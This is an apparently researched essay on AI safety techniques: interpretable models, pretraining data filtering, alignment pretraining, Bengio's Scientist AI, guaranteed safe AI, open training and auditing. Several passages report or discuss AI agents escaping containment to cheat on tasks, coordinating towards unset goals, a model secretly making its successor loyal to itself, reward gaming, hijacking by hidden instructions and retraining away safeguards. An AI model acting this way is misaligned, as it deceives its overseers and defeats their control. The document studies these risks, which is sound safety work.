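Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use models whose reasoning a person can follow. Many of their models were black boxes, either because the calculation was too complicated for anyone to understand or because a company kept it secret. A common remedy is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and offer it as an explanation.

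Rudin thinks that using a second model to explain the first makes matters worse. Nobody would need the first model if the second matched it perfectly. If the second matches it nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a defendant can't tell whether his is one of them.

A model that closely imitates another can still mislead, because the two can reach the same answers from different facts. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores and relied on race, and accused COMPAS of relying on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced similar scores without using race directly. Outsiders could not check because the program's owner keeps the formula secret.

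Rudin's alternative is a three-rule model that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes. It predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A judge can check three rules by hand, and a clerk entering the data has fewer chances to make a mistake. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

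Rudin argues that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, at least for data that come in meaningful columns such as age and income, though most people assume otherwise. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and in the team's assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. She thinks the main obstacle to using readable models is commercial, because nobody has a clear way to make money from a model that consists of three rules and is easy to copy.

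Her evidence is convincing for bail decisions, but language is much harder. Text does not come in meaningful columns, so a language model has to learn its own internal categories from billions of examples, and making these models readable requires large trade-offs.

### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary language model, nearly every artificial neuron is connected to many others, and one neuron may take part in dozens of unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

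The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them twenty simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making its answers worse, which left a small circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has twelve parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers which type it is, and a later component copies the type to the place where the text ends. The model could no longer do the task when the researchers disabled only those few parts, but it still could when they disabled everything else.

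Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and their tests confirmed it. Very long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is the best argument for readable models, because the researchers found the fault by understanding how the model worked, before anyone had encountered it in use.

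Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If computing costs rise in proportion, a model that would normally cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The researchers have also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". One of their more hopeful goals is a readable model as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

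Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained small sparse models alongside ordinary models, with "bridges" that translate the internal signals of one into those of the other. By changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, they could make the ordinary model much more likely to use the wrong mark. They suggest building a sparse model like this for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that researchers could explain many of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which they could not do in ordinary models.

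The deeper objection is that some abilities may have no simple description. Even with unlimited computing power, a circuit for planning a cyberattack might have millions of parts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and expect that people would need automated tools to read such large circuits. People would then have to trust those tools, so part of Rudin's complaint would still apply.

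### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Changing a model's training data costs much less than changing its architecture. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons mostly hides its knowledge, so a clever prompt or further training can recover it. If a model never learned how to culture a pathogen, it can reveal much less when its refusals fail.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* on models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights (parameters) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

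To decide what to remove, the researchers first used another language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. They then ran a simple search to flag every training document with at least two of those terms. Their stronger filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A gentler filter passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts, and discarded about half as many of them as the stronger filter did. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

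The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are harmless but related to dangerous work. When the models had to score each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much, since their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble collecting good text to train on. The public collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

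Filtering did not stop the models from answering well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the dangerous information. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. O'Brien and colleagues found that a further safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal signals on forbidden subjects, stopped the models from using the passages. But no combination of defences worked when they both retrained the model and gave it the passage. A person who can find the right passage needs the model less, though a model might still help an amateur understand it.

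Two other experiments show that the effect of filtering depends heavily on where and how developers do it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by about a third and left its useful abilities intact. That reduction is worthwhile, but about two-thirds of the advantage remained.

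Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a dangerous sentence. They did not have the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on medical exam questions, and its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

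Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but even the largest was much smaller than frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much heavier filtering. Larger models may also work out dangerous facts from harmless text that no filter would remove. For example, a model that understands ordinary virology, chemistry and laboratory practice might combine that knowledge as a skilled scientist would.

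Filtering probably works worst for cybersecurity. A programmer who repairs a security flaw needs to know how an attacker would exploit it, so the same text teaches both skills. Removing enough of that text to make a model harmless would also make the model much less useful for defence. Filtering is therefore better suited to biological weapons than to the kind of attack that AI agents carried out in the summer of 2026.

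Developers may also be reluctant to discard text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, models do best with no filter, because they learn something even from poor text. The experiments tested filters for low-quality writing, so they are not evidence against removing bomb recipes. But good text is scarce, and a company that wants more of it will see a safety filter that discards 8% of a collection as a large loss.

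### Teaching good behaviour from the start

Removing facts from training data does much less to change how a model tends to behave than to change what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic writing has sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge and can emerge from almost any text.

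*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested adding text to a model's training data as well as removing text from it. Training data contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. If most of the AI systems in that writing behave badly, a model might learn that AI assistants behave badly.

The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The training data for the other two included millions of extra documents written by existing models, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems in dangerous situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands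 of imagined situations. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values instead of the developer's.

| Training data | Bad choices in situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
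| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the advantage lasted through later training as a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven common tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. Developers could get most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the first stage of training, so they would not have to retrain from scratch.

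But choosing the better of two written answers is very different from behaving well as an agent with access to a company's computers. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model after later training. If bad examples can end up helping, researchers do not yet understand the effect well enough to rely on it.

Results from other groups conflict. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one study in which the benefits survived later training with rewards, and another in which they mostly disappeared once the model learned to reason at length. The loss after reasoning training matters because frontier developers now rely heavily on such training. The second study also found no clear improvement in more realistic conversations and agent tasks.

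Cost is another problem, because each new model would need to learn the good behaviour again. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) explores whether a larger ordinary model could learn it from a smaller one that already has it. If that worked reliably, a developer could pay for the special training once and reuse the result.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the Turing Award, wants to change what AI models are rewarded for in training. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build what he calls Scientist AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, he discusses the agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had set.

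LawZero blames the usual way of training models for such behaviour. Imitating people can give a model human goals, and rewarding it for answers that users like can teach it to flatter or deceive them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning that a system pursues goals nobody asked for and may not reveal them in its answers.

A Scientist AI would estimate how likely things are and explain its estimates, without trying to make anything happen. It would be trained differently from a chatbot.

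The first difference is how a Scientist AI would treat human writing. Suppose a thousand web pages say that a certain herb cures cancer. An ordinary model learns to write similar pages. A Scientist AI would treat the pages as evidence that people make this claim and look for the best explanation, which might be that the herb works or that people are selling it. It could learn from what people write without taking on their beliefs and aims.

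The second is that training would never reward the system for the consequences of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. For example, a system might forecast whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 5% chance, customers stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but scoring by squared error, a common method, gives an average penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. A system that learned from what happened after its forecasts would therefore score better by causing bank runs, though nobody had given it that aim.

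*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes breaking this link by fixing the training objective so that it does not depend on the system's interactions with the world. It also considers limiting the system to hypothetical questions. In the bank example, one could ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the forecast.

Most customers want AI systems that can act, but a pure forecaster only makes predictions. LawZero therefore proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. When the agent proposes an action, such as running a program, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that it would cause serious harm. Separate software, which people can inspect, then blocks the action if the chance is too high. Bengio also wants to use the system to study how to build more capable AI safely.

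In July 2026 LawZero released a paper with a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, its training method is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in its training would push it to do that. The argument depends on those conditions. For example, if twenty answers each had an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of all twenty going wrong would be 1 in 10⁴⁰, but if one flaw in training caused all twenty errors, that chance could be as high as 1%.

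An honest forecaster could also do harm, for example by answering somebody who asks which of ten changes to a virus would make it spread fastest. LawZero includes a safeguard that withholds answers above a certain level of risk, but the system would still depend on somebody setting that level sensibly, much as a chatbot does.

It is too early to know how much performance a Scientist AI would give up. LawZero says accuracy and safety reinforce each other, but it needs to train a large system to show this. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said he would first demonstrate the method and then seek the money to train at the scale of frontier AI. He also said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. To meet that requirement, LawZero would have to keep pace with the richest companies in the industry.

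LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave it C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says the money will pay for more researchers and computing power in Canada. The grant is large for a non-profit but small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres.

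### Proving what a system cannot do

Engineers already prove that some systems will stay within safe limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out how they might do this for AI. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave, and a safety specification, which defines what must not happen. A verifier then checks that the system obeys the specification in every situation the world model allows. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier can prove an upper limit on the chance of a violation.

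Suppose a warehouse uses AI to drive a cart. The safety specification is that the cart, when moving, must never touch a person. The world model assumes that the cart's sensors detect anyone within 10 metres, that the cart starts braking within half a second, and that it slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. It also assumes that nobody walks faster than 2 metres per second.

The verifier has to consider the worst case, in which a person walks straight towards the cart. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the cart travels 0.5*v* metres before it brakes and *v*²/4 metres while it brakes. The person covers 2 × (0.5 + *v*/2) metres in the same time. At 3 metres per second, these distances total 7.75 metres, so the cart stops in time. At 4 metres per second, they total 11 metres, so the cart may not stop in time. The verifier could approve a speed of up to about 3.7 metres per second.

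The engineers can use this result without understanding the AI that drives the cart. They can let it choose any route and add a small program that stops the cart from going faster than 3 metres per second. If the world model is right, the cart will never run into anyone, however badly the AI behaves.

But the floor may be wet. If the cart can slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 13 metres when travelling at 3 metres per second, and it can hit someone. The mathematics is still correct, but it applies only to a dry floor. Somebody might also run instead of walk, or step out from behind a shelf 2 metres away. The specification can be wrong too, since it does not forbid the cart from knocking a heavy shelf onto somebody.

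A more cautious world model would allow for wet floors, but the cart would have to stay below about 2.4 metres per second even on dry days. Performance suffers each time the engineers add a danger they cannot rule out. They could instead estimate how often the floor is wet. If they correctly estimate that it is wet on at most one shift in a thousand, and the other assumptions hold, the chance of a collision on any shift is at most one in a thousand.

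A language model is far harder to handle this way than a cart. To prove that it will never help anyone build a weapon, engineers would have to define "help" precisely. Their world model would also need to cover what people might do with the language model's answers, including combining answers that look innocent on their own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though not the whole world. For a chatbot with millions of users, those effects might be almost anything.

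Russell accepts that "safe" is too vague to prove, so he prefers narrow red lines. He also suggests starting with AI that works only on formal problems. Such a system would choose the next step in a mathematical proof, and separate software would reject any incorrect step. Its conclusions would therefore follow from the facts it received, and nobody would need to model the behaviour of warehouse workers. It could be very useful, though it would not replace a general assistant.

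To deal with developers who ignore the rules, Russell proposes that computer chips refuse to run any program that does not carry a proof of its safety. The chip could check the proof itself, without a certifying body. This technique, invented by programmers in the 1990s, is called proof-carrying code. Somebody would still have to decide what the proof must show, and governments face the same difficulty in setting a standard for auditors.

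### What frontier developers have tried

Of these methods, frontier developers have publicly adopted only training data selection. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. OpenAI, for example, filtered the training data of the open-weights model it released in 2025, especially to remove dangerous knowledge about biology. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had also hinted at filtering for GPT-4o, one of its main commercial models.

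But outsiders can learn little from this about how well filtering works at that scale. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies hide these details to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. The best public evidence therefore still comes from models with a few billion parameters.

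The more ambitious forms of data selection have not clearly reached frontier models. In early 2026 Tice and colleagues were still recommending that developers add examples of good behaviour to training data. Anthropic has developed a method called GRAM to control access to dual-use abilities, which can serve both good and harmful purposes. It has not tested GRAM at frontier scale or used it in Claude, and it warns that some of these abilities may be impossible to separate from general knowledge.

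The other methods are further from use in frontier models. Nobody has trained a sparse model that approaches frontier ability, and the OpenAI team that built the best-known examples does not expect anyone to. LawZero is still assembling the computing power it needs to work at scale. No frontier language model is known to have the kind of proof that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes.

Anyone who wants safer models within a year or two would do best to fund better ways to select training data, especially to filter out material on biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends filters that developers can share, which would spare each company the work of building its own. Researchers could improve those filters much faster if developers also published their training data and code.

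## The case for open training and publicly funded research

A developer that publishes its training data and code lets any researcher check how it made its model. Supporters of open training prefer this to admitting a few auditors under contract, because the public then doesn't have to trust the auditors or the company's choice of what to show them. But companies seldom earn anything by publishing so much, so arguing for open training largely means arguing for public funding as well.

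### LAION's alternative to a pause

On 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to stop training larger models, LAION published a rival plan. In *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build an international supercomputing facility modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The facility would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Researchers would run it under the supervision of elected institutions, train models like GPT-4 there, and give other researchers the models and the training data.

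Like those who signed the open letter, Schuhmann and colleagues worried that a few companies were developing a powerful technology with little public control. They thought a pause would make this worse, because companies and governments would carry on "in the dark" while public researchers lost the chance to study advanced systems.

The petition didn't call for everything to be published at once, however. The facility would include safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous pathogens, where recognised experts would do the riskiest work and publish their results. The petition doesn't say whether the facility would still release a model that proved dangerous in these laboratories.

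The petition attracted far less support than the open letter. Its goal was 10,000 signatures, according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, but it had 3,627 when it closed after three months. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) marks it as failed.

### What a fully open model includes

Many models described as open are only open-weight. Anyone can download and adapt Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, but Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* explains that the developers of such models do not necessarily disclose their full training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the complete account of its data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, the best-known one.

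OLMo and Apertus are the best-known families of models that disclose much more. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, trained on about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Ai2 has published the exact mixture of text it used, the larger collection it chose from, the code, the training logs and snapshots of the weights from every stage. It has also published the examples and rewards from later training, when the model learned to reason and follow instructions.

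Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the project documents its data, code, methods and alignment principles, which set out how the model should behave, so that others can reproduce them. It also removes personal information from the data and respects website owners' requests to leave their text out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can read images and reason before answering, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

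Ettinger and colleagues compared their best model with the first version of Apertus and others. All the scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Openness | General knowledge (MMLU) | Difficult science questions (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Fully open | 86.4 | 57.5 | 78.1 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Fully open | 88.4 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
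| Apertus Instruct 70B | Fully open | 70.2 | 27.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Open-weight | 88.8 | 67.3 | 70.9 |

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and Apertus did little better. It had not yet had the reasoning training that helps most with such questions. Olmo came close to Qwen and beat it in mathematics, although Ai2 trained Olmo on about a sixth as much text.

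The best closed models are much further ahead. Mozilla puts the leading open-weight models about four months behind them, but those models, such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, are much newer than the Qwen model in the table. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the closed Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of ability in November 2026, nearly a year after Ettinger and colleagues described Olmo 3.1. Apertus's community lead told Swissinfo that his team wanted to give others a foundation to adapt and had never meant to rival ChatGPT. He knows of at least 70 organisations or projects that have used it.

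### What an outsider can do with one

When an open model gives an alarming answer, a researcher can search its training data for a possible source. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool looks for training text that matches the model's words. If Ai2's Olmo model described a step in culturing a pathogen, the researcher might find the same sentence in a published paper. The match would give her a hypothesis to test, but not proof that the model learned the step there, because the training data may describe it in many places.

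To test it, she could take the snapshot from the end of pretraining, remove such papers from the text used in the next stage, and train that stage again. If the new model could no longer supply the step, but a second model trained with the papers left in could, the papers would be the likely cause. The cost is modest. Ettinger and colleagues spent about a day and a half on this stage, using 512 chips for each run. At their price of $2 per chip per hour, one run costs at most about $37,000, though she would also need to repeat the later stages to get a finished assistant. Ai2 also publishes smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments.

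An auditor at a closed company could do the same only if the company lent her its data, code and chips. Even then, other researchers could not repeat her experiment to check for mistakes. When Apollo Research reports on whether OpenAI's training encouraged secret disloyalty, readers will have to rely on Apollo's judgement, whereas anyone who doubted a similar claim about Olmo could examine the training examples and rewards.

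Open data also help researchers check whether a test measures what it is meant to. Ettinger and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers rewarded open-weight models for answers, right or wrong, and the models' scores rose as much as if the rewards had been correct. This can happen because the test questions were already in the training data, which outsiders could not see. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo whose practice questions do not overlap with its earlier training text, so that researchers can study the effect of rewards separately. Safety tests have the same weakness. If a model refuses 490 of 500 requests for help with weapons, but its developer trained it on those requests, researchers can learn little from the result about how it would respond to new ones.

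Researchers already use the snapshots to see when a model learns something. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows Olmo 3 through about forty of them, across all three stages of its basic training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) compares OLMo models after each step of later training, at sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers downloaded every model without asking permission and recorded the exact versions, so others can use the same ones. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo 2 because the researchers knew of no better model of that size with enough snapshots. These papers study language, not safety, but the same method could show at which stage a model began to deceive its users or cheat on tasks.

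### Companies are disclosing less

Commercial developers have moved away from this kind of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover how a model is made, including its data, computing power and cost; 30 cover the model itself and its risks; and 36 cover its use after release. A company gets a point for each question it answers well enough. Seven companies submitted reports about their leading models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, then let the companies respond.

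The average score was about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

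Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the Index. In 2025 the researchers replaced many questions and demanded more useful answers to others, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also shows that only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

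A company that publishes its models' weights may disclose little else. Among companies with open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are much more influential, averaged only 30. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of the weakest areas, and suggest that governments may need to intervene.

The Index measures only what a company tells the public, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. IBM could disclose nearly everything about a model that behaved badly, although researchers would at least have a better chance of finding out why it did.

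### What public money has paid for

Governments could require companies to disclose more, but they can also fund models whose developers have no trade secrets to protect. The best-documented grant is from August 2025, when the US government's National Science Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA together awarded Ai2 $152 million to build fully open models for science, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*.

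That is a lot of money for models of Olmo's present size. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips. The grant would pay for 55 such runs if none of it went to salaries or research. But LAION's 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at the same hourly price, so the grant would cover about a month.

Ai2 plans for larger models. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. The Swiss are also training a larger model. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version, due in 2027, will be the largest the project can train on its own infrastructure, and that training is already running on thousands of chips in Lugano.

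Other public money, such as the C$300 million that Canada and Germany gave LawZero, supports safety research without necessarily producing open models. California's CalCompute may do the same, though the surcharge proposed to help fund it is not yet law.

Europeans have revived the comparison with CERN. *CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, argues that making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU cannot rely on foreign companies or regulation alone to solve it. But CFG would let participating companies earn dividends from models that the proposed laboratory sold. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* offers data and research only to participating companies and countries. A laboratory that had to pay dividends would have some of the same reasons for secrecy as OpenAI. If governments want open training, they need to make publication a condition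 of funding.

Chatham House notes that the comparison is also limited because CERN has concentrated on fundamental science, not technical standards. Governments would still have to set the safety standard if a public laboratory were modelled on it.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model. If someone later finds that it can help make a pathogen, the developer can delete its own copy but not the copies others have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also train away most of the safeguards. Some commenters on LAION's petition raised similar fears about misuse and catastrophe.

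Ordinary faults also last longer in open-weight models. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* reports that Gray Swan, a testing company, found open-weight models generally easier than closed ones to hijack with hidden instructions. An Nvidia model had a 94.3% chance of being hijacked across fifteen attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Google can fix such a fault for all its users at once, whereas users of a downloaded model have to install the fix themselves, provided someone has made one.

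Supporters can answer that today's fully open models add little to the danger, since someone who wants a capable model without safeguards would do better to download Kimi K3 than Olmo. This defends current releases well, but the argument weakens as fully open models improve, and it would not justify being the first to release a model with a dangerous ability. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data offers more lasting protection, at least against biological weapons.

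Countries that depend on foreign companies also benefit from the fact that open models cannot be recalled. The Apertus team built a Swiss model because access to international AI is not guaranteed, and Blick cites the blocking of Claude under American export controls in June 2026. No foreign government can switch off a model that Swiss hospitals and offices run on their own machines. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

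For now, the benefits of publishing models like Olmo and Apertus seem to outweigh the risks. That judgement would have to change for a model that gave an amateur substantial new help with a weapon, because publishing it could not be undone.

### Training records may say little about behaviour

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model or the finished model. They conclude that she can establish how a system behaves only from the finished model. The same data could produce a hiring program that discriminates against women or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer used them, and the same procedure can lead to very different models. They compare testing a finished model to crash-testing a car, where the tester can learn a great deal without looking under the bonnet.

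The amount of data makes the problem worse. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, Olmo's 6 trillion tokens contain about 4.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 34,000 years to finish them. Researchers instead search the data for things they already suspect, so they may miss a harmful pattern that nobody thought to look for.

This argument is convincing against publishing training data as a substitute for tests, but much weaker against fully open models, which outsiders can test as well as inspect. Cen and colleagues themselves want auditors to have some access to data and procedures as well as the finished model. Such records can reveal careless work and help explain bad behaviour. They also help people challenge decisions, as when a rejected job applicant suspects that the program learned from poorly cleaned data.

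Cen and colleagues hesitate to demand full access mainly because companies would lose trade secrets. A publicly funded developer can avoid that problem by agreeing to publish from the start.

### Small models may not resemble frontier models

Even a complete understanding of Olmo might not apply to the models that worry people most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could plan, write software and cooperate over long periods, and researchers can't study how these abilities go wrong in a model that lacks them.

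Ettinger and colleagues had a version of this problem when they built Olmo. To save money, they first tested choices of training data on small models, but on some tasks those models only guessed, so better data made no visible difference. They had to find indirect measures that changed even in small models. Safety researchers would need something similar, such as a sign in a small model that a larger one would learn to deceive. They could not be sure the sign was reliable until somebody had trained the larger model and checked.

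A training method that reduces cheating by about the same amount in models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights is more likely to work in a larger model than one whose effect shrinks with each increase in size. The trend could still break once a model can recognise that researchers are testing it. Small models are therefore best for finding promising methods and ruling out bad explanations. Researchers then have to confirm the results on a frontier model, which for now they can do only at a company or with its permission.

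Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, which gives the Olmo team's side, concedes that "These aren’t huge models" but maintains that fully open models must be competitive, not just copies of what others released six to twelve months earlier. With enough public money, fully open models could come closer to the frontier, and findings about them would be more useful to frontier companies. But a model close enough to the frontier to teach researchers about the worst dangers of frontier models is also likely to have some of those dangers, and publishing its weights would give everyone access to them.

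LAION's secure laboratories offer a solution, though a less open one. A public facility could publish the data, code and weights of its smaller models, and keep the weights of its largest ones inside a laboratory where qualified researchers from any country could apply to work. It would also have to withhold the most dangerous parts of the training recipe, since a rich group could otherwise rebuild the model. The public would again be relying on selected experts for the most powerful models, as it does with METR at Anthropic, but a public body would choose them instead of the company that profits from the model.

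## Can an auditor find what is wrong with a model?

An outside auditor is useful only if she can find a model's faults. Supporters of auditing think a good auditor finds enough of them to make the audit worthwhile. Many who prefer trustworthy design doubt that testing a finished model can show that it is safe. Researchers have hidden faults in models and asked auditors to find them, with mixed results.

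### What a clean test shows

Suppose an auditor gives a coding agent 10,000 tasks and the agent never deletes files without permission. The arithmetic is the same as for Tutt's self-driving cars. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because *e*^(−3) is about 5%. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 0.03%.

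A popular agent might do a billion tasks, so a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a billion, the auditor would need about three billion tests without a failure.

She also has to be sure her tests are independent. If her 10,000 tasks are really 100 tasks, each reworded 100 times, she may learn little more from them than from 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3%.

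Above all, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose one real task in a thousand, but no test task, involves an unusual storage system on which the agent deletes files half the time. The agent would pass every test and then delete files in 500,000 of a billion real tasks, well above the supposed maximum.

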